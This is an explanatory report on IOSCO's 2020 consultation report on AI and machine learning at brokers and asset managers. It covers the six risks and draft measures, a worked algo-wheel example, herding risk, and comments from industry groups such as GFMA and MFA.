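# IOSCO's 2020 consultation report on AI and machine learning by market intermediaries and asset managers

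## How the report was made and what it found firms doing with AI

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) brings together the public authorities that supervise markets in shares, bonds and funds, such as the Financial Conduct Authority in Britain and BaFin in Germany. Its members regulate more than 95% of the world's securities markets in some 130 jurisdictions, according to IOSCO (2025). On 25 June 2020 IOSCO published a consultation report (CR02/2020), *The use of artificial intelligence and machine learning by market intermediaries* (2020), which presented draft guidance on artificial intelligence (AI) for public comment. The report covers market intermediaries and asset managers. Market intermediaries, such as brokers, dealers and investment advisers, stand between investors and markets. Asset managers invest money for clients or funds. IOSCO identified six areas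 of risk and proposed six measures for regulators. It issued final guidance in September 2021.

### Guidance that binds nobody

IOSCO has no legal power over firms. Its members do, each under its own country's law, and IOSCO writes its guidance for them. A recommendation reaches a broker only if the broker's own regulator turns it into a rule or starts asking about it during supervision. The consultation report only encourages members to consider the measures in the context of their own legal frameworks. Such guidance can still influence regulators. About a month after the final version was published, the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton predicted in *Three Takeaways from the IOSCO Report* (2021) that this version would become at least a key frame of reference for securities regulators and perhaps a benchmark.

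IOSCO consults the public on a committee's draft before its governing Board adopts a final text as guidance. The Board gives a committee a mandate, the committee gathers evidence and writes a draft, and IOSCO publishes the draft with questions that anyone may answer. IOSCO posts the responses on its website unless the writer asks for anonymity, and the committee considers them before IOSCO publishes the final version. The 2020 draft has a warning on its cover that the Board had approved it only for consultation.

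Three of the six consultation questions asked for opinions on whether the definitions were right, whether IOSCO had missed any risks, and whether the guidance was suitable. The other three asked firms for more facts about their practices, namely what they told clients about their use of AI, how they decided how much to tell them, and how they applied proportionality, the principle that requirements should match the risk, complexity and impact of an activity.

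### From mandate to publication

IOSCO's Board chose AI and machine learning as one of five policy priorities in October 2018, according to the Secretary General's report. *Board Priorities* (2019), IOSCO's work programme of March 2019, included a plan for a consultation. In April 2019 the Board gave the work to two of its policy committees, Committee 3 on market intermediaries and Committee 5 on investment management. Their mandate, as summarised in IOSCO's 2019 annual report, was to examine best practices in supervising AI and then propose guidance for member jurisdictions.

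The committees had a draft before the pandemic. According to IOSCO's *Board Priorities* (2020), dated 30 January, IOSCO had consulted the industry during 2019 and had already developed its proposed guidance. It planned to publish the draft early in 2020 and finish by the end of the year. On 8 April, IOSCO (2020) put the AI project on a list of work to pause or delay because regulators and firms were busy with the COVID-19 crisis. The draft still came out eleven weeks later, in June 2020, with comments due by 26 October. Because of this timetable, it largely describes the industry as it was in 2019.

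IOSCO published the consultation report on 25 June 2020, according to the original announcement, which Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Consults On AI/ML Guidance For Market Intermediaries And Asset Managers* (2020) reproduces. Regulation Tomorrow (2020) reported the same date. Some later accounts give the wrong year. The law firm CMS, in *IOSCO* (2021), and the legal publisher Conventus Law (2021) both wrote June 2021. When IOSCO (2021) announced the final guidance on 7 September 2021, it referred to a consultation report "published in June" and gave no year. The error matters a little because it makes the revision appear to have taken a few months, when it took over fourteen.

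### The evidence and its limits

IOSCO surveyed firms, held roundtables and contacted asset managers directly. Its two accounts of this work differ slightly. In the consultation report, IOSCO says it surveyed market intermediaries and held roundtables with them, and mentions only "outreach" to asset managers. In its *Annual Report 2020*, IOSCO attributes the survey to Committee 3, and the roundtables and bilateral meetings to Committee 5. In both accounts, the evidence about asset managers seems to have come mainly from conversations.

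The consultation report gives no sample size, response rate or adoption rates. It does not explain how IOSCO chose the firms or list the countries where they worked. It describes the findings as applying to "some firms", "many firms" or "most firms" without giving totals. Readers can tell that a practice existed, which may be nearly all a regulator looking for risks needs, but not how common it was or whether large and small firms differed by much. Firms willing to discuss AI with regulators may also have been unusually advanced or unusually careful, and readers cannot check this. The report also provides no baseline for measuring growth in a later survey.

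### The draft definitions

IOSCO defined AI as "a combination of mass data, sufficient computing resources and machine learning", and then called machine learning (ML) "a sub-set of AI". These two statements do not fit together well. If ML is a component of every AI system, it cannot also be just one kind of AI among others.

The first definition also excludes any program that follows rules written by hand, however elaborate. Yet IOSCO discusses automated investment advisers, or robo-advisers, at some length and reports that most of them use simple rules of this kind. The draft guidance therefore left it unclear whether an ordinary robo-adviser was covered.

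The report describes ML in two ways. The first is a method of "designing a sequence of actions to solve a problem" that improves automatically through experience. This doesn't fit credit monitoring, which the report includes among the uses of ML, because a model that estimates how likely a customer is to default produces a number, not a sequence of actions. The second description is better. It covers programs that search large quantities of data for patterns and work inductively, from past cases to future ones, whereas traditional algorithms work deductively from given rules. But this description is so broad that it could include a plain statistical regression fitted to past prices, which finance used long before AI became a concern.

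IOSCO then sorts ML into categories. In supervised learning, the algorithm trains on examples labelled with the right answer, such as old loans marked "repaid" or "defaulted", and predicts the answer for new ones. In unsupervised learning, the examples have no labels, and the algorithm looks for groups of similar cases. Both descriptions are sound, but the entry for reinforcement learning has a plain mistake. IOSCO describes an algorithm that receives unlabelled data, must find clusters with similar characteristics, and gets feedback as it chooses an action for each data point. The clustering part is unsupervised learning, and its wording is nearly the same as that of the entry that follows.

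IOSCO's footnote cites the 1998 textbook by the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, which defines reinforcement learning differently, as learning by trial and reward. A program takes an action, observes what happens, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its choices to collect more reward over time. It doesn't need to sort data into clusters. IOSCO's own example makes sense only under the textbook's definition. Some market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell so that others can trade, were using reinforcement learning to reduce the risk of holding unsold stock. Here the actions might be the prices the firm quotes, and the reward might be its trading profit minus a penalty for a large inventory.

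IOSCO's *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets* (2025) corrected the definition of reinforcement learning to a system that learns from feedback. It describes an example from Nasdaq, which won approval in 2023 for an order type that waits a few milliseconds before it can trade. Every 30 seconds, a reinforcement learning model uses more than 140 data points to determine whether to lengthen or shorten the wait for each security. The model is meant to get more orders filled while limiting how far the price moves after a trade.

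None of the six draft measures depends on the category of ML, so the mistake did little harm to the guidance. The confusion over what counts as AI was more serious because it affected which firms the guidance covered. IOSCO revised the definitions after the consultation.

### What firms used AI for

The firms that IOSCO heard from were mostly adding AI to existing processes to cut costs and work faster. They were cautious about using it in robo-advice. Most robo-advisers followed fixed rules, though some had begun to use ML to make predictions. At most firms that used ML in advice, the system proposed a recommendation or a mix of assets, and a human adviser reviewed it before it went to the client.

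In risk management, intermediaries used ML to watch for early signs that a customer might default and to keep the customer's risk profile up to date, which helped them judge when to write off a debt. Other systems analysed volatility and liquidity, or scanned staff e-mails for suspicious patterns. Some hedge funds and asset managers used ML to track the behaviour of their own individual portfolio managers.

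Client checks were another established use. A firm must verify who its customers are before it sells them anything, a duty known as "know your customer". Firms used ML to help spot forged photo IDs and recognise the same person in different photographs. They also used it to compare clients and transactions with sanctions lists and to look for signs of money laundering or fraud.

An algo wheel is software that chooses or recommends a trading algorithm for an order. Investors rarely send a large order to the market whole, because it would move the price. Brokers therefore offer algorithms that split the order up and time the pieces, and a fund may have many to choose from. According to IOSCO, the wheel first gathers data on past trades and classifies them by how they performed. For a new order, it predicts how the available strategies and brokers' algorithms would perform, picks one and routes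 the order there. After the trade, it generates a report on how, where and why the trade took place. The purpose is best execution, meaning the best result reasonably available to the client. Simple orders go through the wheel, and human traders spend their time on the difficult ones.

Many intermediaries offered such software to clients, and some asset managers were starting to use it. IOSCO noted that algo wheels may have different functions in different parts of the world. It gave no figures on whether they improved prices. Such figures would be useful because a wheel learns from past orders, and a broker who used to receive the hardest orders will have the worst record unless the software corrects for difficulty.

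Portfolio managers had already been using supervised learning for several years, for small-scale pattern recognition and simple predictions that supported trading decisions. Pressure on fees was pushing them to expand their use of such techniques. Some who had relied on traditional company research were adding social media and geospatial data to find trade ideas or forecast prices. Others used the techniques to price new investment products by comparing them with existing ones of similar structure.

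Some firms had decided not to use AI, or to limit their use of it until they could comply with the law. Many survey respondents told IOSCO that they lacked the people or expertise to fully understand the algorithms at every level. Old computer systems were also an obstacle, and cost may have been one for smaller firms.

### "Nascent" use in 2020 and the figures of 2025

Overall, IOSCO judged that AI at asset managers was in its "nascent stages" and mainly supported human decisions. The Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, agreed in its comment letter, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning by Market Intermediaries* (2020). The Global Financial Markets Association, which speaks for banks and dealers, similarly described use as growing but in many cases at a very early stage in its own letter (GFMA 2020). Both groups had an interest in this conclusion,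 since it is a good argument for going slowly with new rules.

IOSCO first gave figures on firms' use of AI in its March 2025 report, for which it ran two surveys during 2024. One went to regulators and self-regulatory organisations (industry bodies with supervisory duties of their own), and 30 answered. The other went through IOSCO's affiliate members, such as exchanges and trade associations, and drew 184 responses from the industry. Of these respondents, 49% had adopted AI, with 41% using it in production and 8% in a pilot.

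The two surveys give very different impressions of the same activities because the regulators ticked any use they had seen, or expected soon, anywhere in their market, while the industry respondents reported their own current and near-term uses.

| Use of AI | Regulators and self-regulatory bodies (30) | Industry respondents (184) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic trading | 63.3% | 7.6% (with high-frequency trading and market making) |
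| Robo-advice | 60.0% (with asset management) | 6.5% |
| Internal productivity support | 50.0% | 30.4% |
| Investment research | 40.0% | 27.7% (with market analysis) |

The 60% figure for robo-advice and asset management means that 18 of 30 regulators reported AI use in that area, not that 60% of asset managers use AI. One firm using AI in a country could be enough for its regulator to report it.

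The 49% figure may also be unrepresentative of the industry. More than half of the industry respondents were in Central or South America and another 15% were in Africa. Two thirds had no more than about 1,000 employees, and only 54% were advisers, broker-dealers or asset managers. Eight had invested more than $10 million in AI. Six of those were based mainly in emerging markets, which led IOSCO to suspect that global firms with heavy investments had not answered the question. On the other hand, the survey was voluntary, and firms interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. IOSCO calls the results indicative rather than definitive.

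Outside research cited in the same report suggests much wider use among asset managers. The consultancy Mercer found that 90% of investment managers were using AI in investment research or planning to, and Coalition Greenwich found that 85% of asset managers were already using AI. Coalition Greenwich also found that only 25% of traders at investing firms were considering AI for equity trading.

These figures can't give a growth rate because there is no figure for 2020. They do show that "nascent" was a poor description of asset managers' AI use by 2024, at least for research. The older pattern of using AI to support human decisions had lasted better, since the managers in Mercer's survey still described their use that way. The most common use among IOSCO's industry respondents was internal productivity support, such as coding, drafting and summarising. About a quarter reported internal chatbots,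 which IOSCO did not list as a use in 2020.

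## The six risks and the six draft measures

The six areas of risk IOSCO identified are governance and oversight; the development, testing and monitoring of algorithms; data quality and bias; transparency and explainability; outsourcing; and ethics. In the consultation report, IOSCO says only that each of its six draft measures addresses one or more of these risks. Explainability and ethics have no measure of their own, and Measure 3, on staff skills, does not belong to any single risk. The law firm Deacons nevertheless matched each measure to one risk in an article for Hong Kong readers carried by Conventus Law (2020). It paired Measure 3 with ethics, perhaps because those were the two left over.

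| Risk | Measures that bear on it most | What regulators should do |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | 1 (senior responsibility), 3 (skills) | Consider requiring 1; require 3 |
| Development, testing and monitoring | 2 (testing and monitoring) | Require |
| Data quality and bias | 6 (data controls) | Consider requiring |
| Transparency and explainability | 5 (disclosure), 3 (skills) | Consider requiring 5; require 3 |
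| Outsourcing | 4 (suppliers), 3 (skills) | Require |
| Ethical concerns | No direct match; parts of 1 and 6 | Consider requiring |

Under IOSCO's draft, regulators "should require" Measures 2, 3 and 4 but only "should consider" requirements under Measures 1, 5 and 6. A regulator can therefore follow Measure 6 by considering data controls and deciding against them, but it needs a rule on testing to follow Measure 2, although it faces no penalty for not having one. Summaries can easily miss this difference. The law firm A&O Shearman's *International Organization of Securities Commissions Proposes Artificial Intelligence Requirements for Market Intermediaries* (2020), published the same day as the consultation report, described guidance that "would require" firms to do all six things.

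IOSCO does not explain why it used a firmer verb for some measures than for others. Many countries already had general rules on systems, controls and outsourcing, so using the firmer verb for those topics may have added little, but Measure 1 has the weaker verb even though these countries also had general rules on the accountability of senior managers. The difference is also less clear in the explanations under the measures, where IOSCO writes that firms "should" disclose meaningful information and "should" ensure good data, without "consider".

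### Governance and skills

Most firms put AI through their existing approval process. They generally did not regard ML algorithms as fundamentally different from older ones, and few saw a need to change their controls. Most accepted that senior leaders were ultimately responsible for AI, but at some firms each department decided whether to involve them. Many firms had no compliance staff with enough programming background to challenge the developers of an ML algorithm. Some kept such poor records that compliance staff could not tell which parts of the business relied on AI.

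Under Measure 1, regulators should consider requiring firms to make designated senior managers responsible for overseeing AI, from development through to monitoring. Firms would document their governance and set clear lines of accountability. A suitably senior person with the relevant skills would sign off the first deployment and every substantial update. This responsibility extends to models bought from others. The consultation report also calls for an audit trail of AI use across the business to address the record-keeping problem. Senior managers who lack technical knowledge may appoint colleagues to help them but remain ultimately accountable. IOSCO also suggested that regulators and firms might look at the responsibilities of data scientists and engineers, whose jobs regulators have not usually examined.

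In the stronger wording of Measure 3, regulators should require firms to have the skills to develop, test, deploy, monitor and oversee their AI. Compliance and risk teams should be able to "understand and challenge" the algorithms and to vet outside suppliers, including their expertise. Firms should also keep enough documentation for a model to keep working after the data scientist who built it leaves.

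Deacons thought compliance and risk teams might struggle to meet this standard, particularly where an algorithm develops in unexpected ways. The shortage of expertise that firms had reported to IOSCO supports this concern. IOSCO suggested mixed teams of business users, data scientists, IT staff, and risk and compliance officers. This is probably the realistic way to meet the standard, because a compliance officer who cannot read the code can still question someone who can. But the measure places the duty to understand on the compliance and risk teams.

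### Testing before and after launch

Most firms had no testing framework specifically for AI and used the one they had for other software. At some firms, risk and compliance teams concentrated on development and testing, and once a model was live, the business line that used it also checked it. IOSCO thought this inadequate because an ML model can behave unpredictably when the data contain new patterns or too much noise, or after a subtle shift in market conditions.

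IOSCO overstated part of this argument when it wrote that ML algorithms "continually learn and develop over time". Some do, but others may stay unchanged until the firm retrains them, and these can still fail when the market moves away from their training data. IOSCO wanted any material change to a firm's systems to trigger new tests, which is a sound rule for updated models. If only the market changes, the rule doesn't trigger a test, and the firm has to rely on monitoring.

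Under Measure 2, regulators should require firms to test AI in an environment separate from the live one before deployment. The tests should show that the AI behaves as expected in stressed and unstressed markets and complies with regulation. The measure also calls for validation "on a continuous basis", and the explanation under it adds real-time monitoring and a kill switch that can stop an algorithm at once. The right people must have access to the switch, and the firm must test it before launch and have a back-up ready.

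These ideas come from rules on automated trading. According to an annex to the consultation report, Britain already required firms to monitor trading algorithms in real time and to be able to centrally shut down one or a whole group of them. Canada expected firms to be able to disengage an automated trading system immediately. Deacons told Hong Kong firms that the measures would be familiar from the local code on electronic trading, but that IOSCO's proposals covered a firm's whole business.

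That wider scope makes some of the measures harder to apply. Real-time monitoring suits a system that may send many orders a minute better than a model that checks photo IDs or ranks shares for research, where errors may take weeks to show up. Switching off an ID checker also stops the firm from taking on customers unless staff can do the checks by hand. IOSCO softened the wording on real-time monitoring after the consultation.

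### Data quality and bias

A model can pick up bias from the data used to build it. IOSCO gave the example of a questionnaire whose phrasing or order pushes people towards certain answers, which influence the model's output. French regulators had pointed out that models based on past behaviour work less well for younger customers, who have little history.

Firms can also add bias while cleaning their data. Cleaning is often necessary, but IOSCO noted that deciding what counts as an error is subjective. For example, an analyst who deletes extreme price moves as mistakes may leave a trading model with no record of a crash.

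Under Measure 6, regulators should consider requiring controls to ensure that data are good enough "to prevent biases" and broad enough for the intended use. Firms should check their sources and make sure the data represent the people the model will apply to. They should look for openly discriminatory variables, such as gender, and for combinations of harmless-looking variables that have a similar effect. They should also examine the model's outputs.

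The word "prevent" was too strong because no firm can guarantee unbiased data. Cleaning data can itself introduce bias, as IOSCO had acknowledged a few pages earlier. IOSCO also used "bias" to mean both unfair treatment of a group and unrepresentative data that make predictions worse. Correcting one may leave the other in place. For example, a data set can accurately describe a firm's existing customers and still reflect whatever kept other people from becoming customers.

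### Explainability and disclosure

Some ML models are "black boxes", whose outputs people cannot readily explain. IOSCO warned that a firm using an unexplainable algorithm to refine a trading strategy could face unacceptable legal and regulatory risk, but also that too much openness could confuse clients or help people manipulate a model. Most firms supported disclosure to investors in general terms, but others opposed revealing their specific methods. Some wanted to say more about AI in investment decisions than in administration, and some thought that retail and institutional clients might need different information.

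Under Measure 5, regulators should consider requiring firms to give clients meaningful information about AI that affects their outcomes, in language investors can understand. Regulators should also consider what information they need from firms for proper oversight.

Neither half of the disclosure measure requires a firm to explain a particular decision. A broker could tell clients, clearly and truthfully, that a neural network produces its recommendations, yet not know why it produced a particular one. According to the annex, some national regulators had gone further. Germany's BaFin said in a 2018 study that supervisors would not accept a model presented as an unexplainable black box. French regulators wanted firms to be able to explain both how an algorithm works in general and what led to a given decision.

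IOSCO did not propose either rule. It had observed that a duty to understand an algorithm fully throughout its life limits the use of algorithms that evolve after deployment. Its closest proposal was Measure 3, under which compliance and risk staff must understand the algorithms the firm uses.

### Outsourcing

Some larger firms built their AI in-house or with outside help, while smaller firms tended to buy it. Many firms also used outside data, and some relied on cloud computing. The firms that depend most on suppliers may therefore have the least expertise to vet them.

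Under Measure 4, regulators should require firms to understand their dependence on suppliers and monitor the suppliers' performance. The contract should state the supplier's functions and responsibilities, and set clear performance indicators and sanctions for poor performance. A small broker may be unable to get such terms from a large technology company, and may have to accept the standard contract or do without the service.

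IOSCO noted in 2025 that its members do not directly regulate most technology providers. By 2020, China had partly addressed this by requiring suppliers of important information systems to market intermediaries to file with the securities regulator, according to the consultation report's annex.

### Ethics

IOSCO's Fintech Network, which its members set up in 2018 to share experience of financial technology, had studied the ethics of AI. It singled out robo-advice as a use with significant ethical implications. In the consultation report IOSCO lists the network's five themes:

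- Beneficence: the firm uses the model in good faith, in the interests of investors and with market integrity.
- "Non-malfeasance": people can interpret the model's decisions well enough to find misconduct.
- Human autonomy: people control what the model may decide, and can audit it.
- Justice: senior people are accountable for the model and understand it, and the firm knows how open it must be with its own staff and with clients.
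- Explainability: people can explain the model's outcomes.

The first four ethical themes are named after the usual principles of medical ethics, but their content differs. In medicine, justice is mostly about treating people fairly and distributing care, whereas IOSCO uses it to mean accountability and transparency. As a result, IOSCO does not mention discrimination under the theme closest to it, but deals with it in the surrounding text and under Measure 6. Much of the rest of the ethics discussion repeats, in moral terms, what IOSCO had already written about governance and explainability.

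Ethics did not get its own measure, possibly because firms told IOSCO that they could handle the ethics of AI within their existing culture and codes of conduct. The only draft guidance on ethics is a brief instruction under Measure 1 that regulators consider requiring firms to assess whether they apply AI "in an ethical manner", a standard that supervisors could not easily test firms against.

### Proportionality

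IOSCO wanted regulators to apply all six measures proportionately, considering the activity, its complexity, the risks, and the possible effect on clients and market integrity. Size should not be the only factor, because a fairly small firm can disturb a market. A client-facing tool may deserve stricter treatment than one used in the back office.

IOSCO set no thresholds and left the judgement to each regulator. Singapore's principles, summarised in the annex, show more clearly how proportionality works in practice. Under them, a firm should validate a complex deep learning model frequently if important decisions depend on it. For simpler and less important models, a check every quarter, every year or less often is enough. IOSCO's draft does not distinguish between models in this way when it calls for real-time monitoring.

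### A worked example

In an invented example, a broker with 20 staff pays $5,000 a month for an ML algo wheel, software that picks a trading algorithm for each order. It handles $20 million of client orders a day, spread evenly through the day. The supplier trained the wheel on twelve calm months, when the best choice was usually algorithm A, which trades slowly. The wheel sends 60% of orders by value to A. Trading costs clients 0.05% of the value of their orders, or $10,000 a day.

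Then the market becomes volatile. Prices move against the orders while A waits, and A's cost rises to 0.20%. The $12 million of orders sent to A now costs $24,000 a day, while the other $8 million still costs $4,000. Clients pay $28,000 a day, $18,000 more than before. The supplier retrains the wheel only every three months, so the wheel keeps sending most orders to A.

Under Measure 1, a named director signs off the wheel before launch and takes responsibility for it. Under Measure 2, the broker tests it on data from an earlier volatile period, which might reveal A's weakness. If the tests miss the weakness, live monitoring should catch it. The broker has set an alarm at an average cost of 0.10%, and the average is now 0.14%. If the broker uses the kill switch at midday, clients will have lost an extra $9,000. With only a monthly review, they would lose an extra $360,000 over 20 trading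 days. Traders choose the algorithms by hand while the wheel is off.

Measure 3 requires someone in compliance or risk to be able to ask why the wheel favors A and to judge the answer. In a firm of 20, there may be nobody who can do this, and the director then has little basis for signing off. The contract under Measure 4 sets a cost limit and provides for a refund of one month's fee, $5,000, if the wheel exceeds it. The refund is less than clients lost in the first morning, and it goes to the broker, not the clients.

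In line with Measure 5, the broker has told clients that software chooses the algorithm from past results and may do worse when conditions change. IOSCO proposed no specific duty to report incidents, so whether the broker must report the failure depends on its regulator. Under Measure 6, the broker finds that the training data were accurate but too narrow. The supplier retrains the wheel on data that includes volatile periods, the broker tests it again, and the director approves the update. Proportionality might allow the broker simpler paperwork, but its size would not excuse it from these controls, because the wheel affects the prices clients get.

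### When many firms' models act alike

Suppose 50 such brokers use the same wheel and together send $600 million of orders a day to algorithm A. When the market turns, all their alarms may go off at about the same time. If they all switch to a faster algorithm, they could push prices further in the same direction, even though each of them may have followed all six measures.

The draft guidance hardly deals with systemic risk from widespread AI use. The Board had asked the committees to address conduct risk, the risk that a firm's own behaviour harms clients or markets. In the main text of the report, IOSCO mentions the concentration of suppliers and writes that widespread AI use could create unexpected links between institutions. It also wants tests to reflect "systematic risks" (possibly a slip for "systemic"), but a broker testing its own AI cannot see what other brokers are using.

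The fuller warnings are in the annexes. French regulators feared that algorithms built on similar variables could lead high-frequency traders to adopt the same strategy and buy or sell in large quantities together. Luxembourg's regulator worried about many institutions using one trading algorithm, especially a faulty one, and wanted someone to monitor the effects across the system and issue warnings. The Chinese entry recommended watching the concentration of suppliers to keep trading strategies from converging. A second annex summarised a 2017 report by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors the world's financial system, on similar links between firms. None of these warnings became a measure, and commenters do not seem to have pressed the point, as herding is not among the missing risks that IOSCO listed in its final report.

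The seriousness of the danger is disputed. In November 2024 the FSB warned that common models and data could make firms' trading, lending and pricing more alike and so amplify market stress. Some market participants told IOSCO for its 2025 report that models, data and uses would be varied enough to avoid this. The same report quotes Gary Gensler and Lily Bailey, who argued in November 2020 that finance often becomes more uniform after an early period of competition. It also cites research linking early rule-based trading programs to herding in the 1987 stock market crash, so the problem can arise without ML.

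IOSCO concluded in 2025 that there was not enough data to assess the risk fully. A single firm could not supply that data, but a regulator could gather some of it by asking every firm which models and suppliers it uses. The second half of Measure 5 already gave regulators a reason to request this information.

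## Who commented and whether they thought AI needed its own guidance

IOSCO received 22 responses to the consultation report. It had promised in the report to post them on its website, but there appears to be no public collection. The feedback statement annexed to the final report summarises the comments without naming the respondents. At least six respondents identified themselves by publishing or announcing their letters.

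Three of the six are trade associations for firms that the guidance would affect. All three dated their letters 26 October 2020, the last day for comments. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA) speaks for banks and dealers through member associations in Europe, Asia and North America. The Managed Funds Association (MFA) represents managers of alternative funds, such as hedge funds. Its more than 140 member firms managed nearly $1.6 trillion. BVI (2020), the association of the German fund industry, had 114 members managing more than €3 trillion for retail and institutional investors.

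The other respondents are more varied. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF, 2020) promotes a standard code for identifying companies in financial data. The FinTech Association of Hong Kong wrote jointly with LITE Lab at the University of Hong Kong, and HKU Law's *Response to IOSCO Consultation on Use of AI and Machine Learning* (2021) summarises their views. The accountants' body CPA Canada announced a submission without setting out its positions.

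No letter from an investor group has been found, so their views on the draft are unknown. CPA Canada consulted investors for its submission, along with business leaders, auditors, regulators, academics and AI researchers. The CFA Institute (2025), which advocates investor protection and represents investment professionals, wrote to IOSCO about the March 2025 report rather than the 2020 draft. The lack of letters from investor groups matters most for the disclosure measure, because the most detailed comments on what clients need to know came from associations of the firms that would have to make the disclosures.

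IOSCO wrote in the feedback statement that all respondents recognised the importance of regulatory frameworks around AI. MFA fits that description only loosely, because it accepted the general rules that already applied to its members but opposed new ones for AI.

### MFA's case against all six measures

MFA concluded that managers of alternative funds needed none of the six measures. It argued mainly that AI is a tool for one or more steps of an investment process that regulators already supervise. For example, a program might read a company's quarterly reports and rate its outlook, as an analyst used to do, but a portfolio manager would still decide whether to buy the shares. Another program might search market data for patterns, and a researcher would judge which were just coincidence. Firms have controls at each step, so MFA saw no need for new rules when one step uses a new tool.

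MFA then objected to the measures one by one. It pointed to existing American and European rules on senior responsibility and testing. The European Union's main law on investment firms, for instance, already required governance, testing, controlled deployment of algorithms and real-time monitoring. MFA argued that regulators should not dictate the penalties in contracts with suppliers, since firms generally drop suppliers that perform badly. It doubted that investors would gain much from a disclosure that ML helped a fund choose a broker. It also wanted regulators to weigh any request for a model's details against the harm to the firm and its investors if trade secrets got out.

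MFA's best objection was that it is impractical to expect compliance staff to understand a model as well as a research scientist with a doctorate. It compared the model to a human portfolio manager, whose decisions a compliance officer may not be able to explain but whose trades should be of an expected size and frequency. This standard is sensible and probably more useful than reading code. But it works only if someone has recorded how the model should behave and keeps checking that it does, which is much of what IOSCO wanted from the measure on testing and monitoring.

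MFA's argument from existing law supports a narrower conclusion than the one it drew. MFA cited only US and EU law, while IOSCO writes for regulators worldwide, and those without such rules could still use the guidance. The EU requirements MFA listed also seem to be mostly about trading, and a rule on controlling orders does little to govern a model that ranks companies for research.

MFA also acknowledged that firms may link automated tasks so that one program acts on another's output. This was an exception to its account of human control, because people exercise judgement when they design and test such a chain, but not necessarily each time it runs.

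IOSCO's own findings give some reason to doubt that existing controls were enough. It found that some firms paid less attention to models once they were in use, and that many lacked compliance staff who could challenge the developers. MFA wrote only that live tools "may be" monitored in real time, depending on the tool and its use. MFA also said that finance differed from the fields where AI had advanced most because markets are "non-stationary", meaning that their patterns change over time. Changing patterns are also a reason to watch a model closely after launch.

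MFA could still be right despite this evidence. IOSCO had little evidence on asset managers and did not count the firms with weak monitoring. Hedge funds may have done better, though MFA gave no figures to show it. If firms were neglecting monitoring that the law already required, regulators could enforce the law without issuing new guidance.

MFA also conceded more than its conclusion suggests. It suggested that regulators clarify, within existing rules, that firms should fit their supervision to the technology they use, and non-binding guidance is a natural way to do that. It limited its comments to alternative funds and accepted that AI decisions affecting consumers might need different treatment. Its web summary of the letter omits the limit to alternative funds and describes the measures as possibly too broad for "the asset management sector". BVI, which is in the same sector, was more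 favourable.

### Why MFA thought consumer bias unlikely

MFA accepted that controls on data quality and bias might be appropriate for other uses of AI, but argued that its own members did not need them. It said managers already have a strong incentive to clean their data, because poor data tends to produce poor investment results. It added that they generally avoid collecting information that identifies individuals and do not use large data sets in ways that affect consumers.

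The last two reasons are fairly convincing about discrimination, because a model that predicts the price of copper makes no decision about any member of the public, unlike one that screens applicants for a brokerage account. The argument would weaken if a manager started using AI to assess individual clients.

The incentive argument is weaker. IOSCO was also concerned about data that give a misleading picture of the market, and a manager who wants good data can still fail to notice that a data set is too narrow. Some of the losses would fall on the fund's investors, who MFA says include pension plans and university endowments. MFA had good reason to distinguish hedge funds from retail brokers on fairness, but hedge funds still need some data controls.

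### GFMA and technology-neutral rules

GFMA proposed changes or clarifications to all six measures but did not ask IOSCO to drop the guidance. As a general principle, it preferred technology-neutral regulation, which governs an activity and its outcomes whatever technology a firm uses. For example, a broker must seek the best result for a client whether a trader or an algo wheel chooses where to send the order. GFMA argued that regulators should not add requirements where AI leaves the risks of an activity unchanged, because new requirements could overlap or conflict with existing ones. It wanted IOSCO to check existing rules for gaps and to consider focusing on uses of AI that might pose a high risk to clients.

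Some of IOSCO's own reasoning supports the view that AI doesn't need its own guidance. IOSCO wrote in the consultation report that firms need robust testing whether they use AI or traditional algorithms. If so, a general rule on testing algorithms might be enough.

General rules leave open how they apply to a new technology. For example, a rule that firms must test a system before using it does not settle whether a model that retrains itself every week counts as a new system each time. Neutral wording can also have unequal effects. As IOSCO had noted, a duty to explain an algorithm throughout its life is hardest to meet for algorithms that keep changing. Guidance on how to comply might have helped the firms that were holding back from AI for legal reasons.

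GFMA's test was whether AI creates new risks or changes existing ones, and people can apply it differently. GFMA suggested, without giving a reason, that AI used in market making should not face the same requirements as trading algorithms. This is hard to justify by GFMA's own standard, the effect on clients and markets, because other investors trade at the prices a market maker quotes and a faulty model could do harm quickly.

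GFMA also wanted regulators in different countries to harmonise their approaches. Many of its members work across borders, and differing rules add cost and complexity. That aim is slightly at odds with its preference for general rules, since regulators who each apply their own general rules to AI may reach different answers. Shared guidance could make those answers more alike, but IOSCO's guidance left too much to national discretion to ensure much consistency.

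GFMA made a similar case in its comments on IOSCO's 2025 report. It argued that many areas of policy already applied to AI, and gave the management of outside suppliers as a key example (GFMA, 2025). In support it quoted IOSCO's 2021 AI guidance, which had by then become part of the existing framework that GFMA wanted regulators to take into account.

### Whether the draft ignored existing rules

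GFMA had a "strong concern" about Chapter 5 of the consultation report, which covers firms' responses to the risks. It complained that IOSCO had left out the procedures firms already used to control AI, and so had assumed that no existing rules dealt with the risks.

This misdescribes the draft, whose Chapter 5 opens with a section on obligations under existing regulations. IOSCO mentions general rules on systems and controls, senior managers' accountability, risk management, outsourcing and governance. It adds that many jurisdictions already required firms to test algorithms away from the market and monitor them throughout their use, but that few had rules specifically for AI. Annex 1 has about eleven pages on what individual regulators were doing. GFMA had evidently seen some of this, because a footnote in its letter refers to the British rules on senior managers that IOSCO had described.

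A narrower version of the complaint is fair. IOSCO described existing rules but did not compare them with its six measures to find gaps. Its list of ways to reduce the risks covered culture, accountability, skills and operational resilience, but not model risk management, the checks that many regulators require on the models a firm relies on. The draft gave banks that already did these checks little indication of what more they should do.

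But GFMA noted that such controls were most common at firms under prudential regulation (supervision of financial soundness), such as banks. A small independent broker might have much less in place. The gaps would therefore have differed between firms and countries, and IOSCO left the comparison GFMA wanted to national regulators. IOSCO also told firms to consider whether their existing processes were still adequate for AI, which GFMA's list of existing controls does not show.

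### Firms outside the rules

GFMA also pointed out that none of the measures in IOSCO's guidance would cover firms that operate in capital markets but fall outside the scope of regulated activities. This would be true even if those firms used the same AI for the same purpose as a regulated competitor. GFMA thought this gap would make competition unfair and limit what authorities could know about the governance of AI across the market.

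GLEIF, citing the FSB, raised a related concern that dependence on outside technology suppliers could create new companies that matter to the whole financial system but are beyond regulators' reach.

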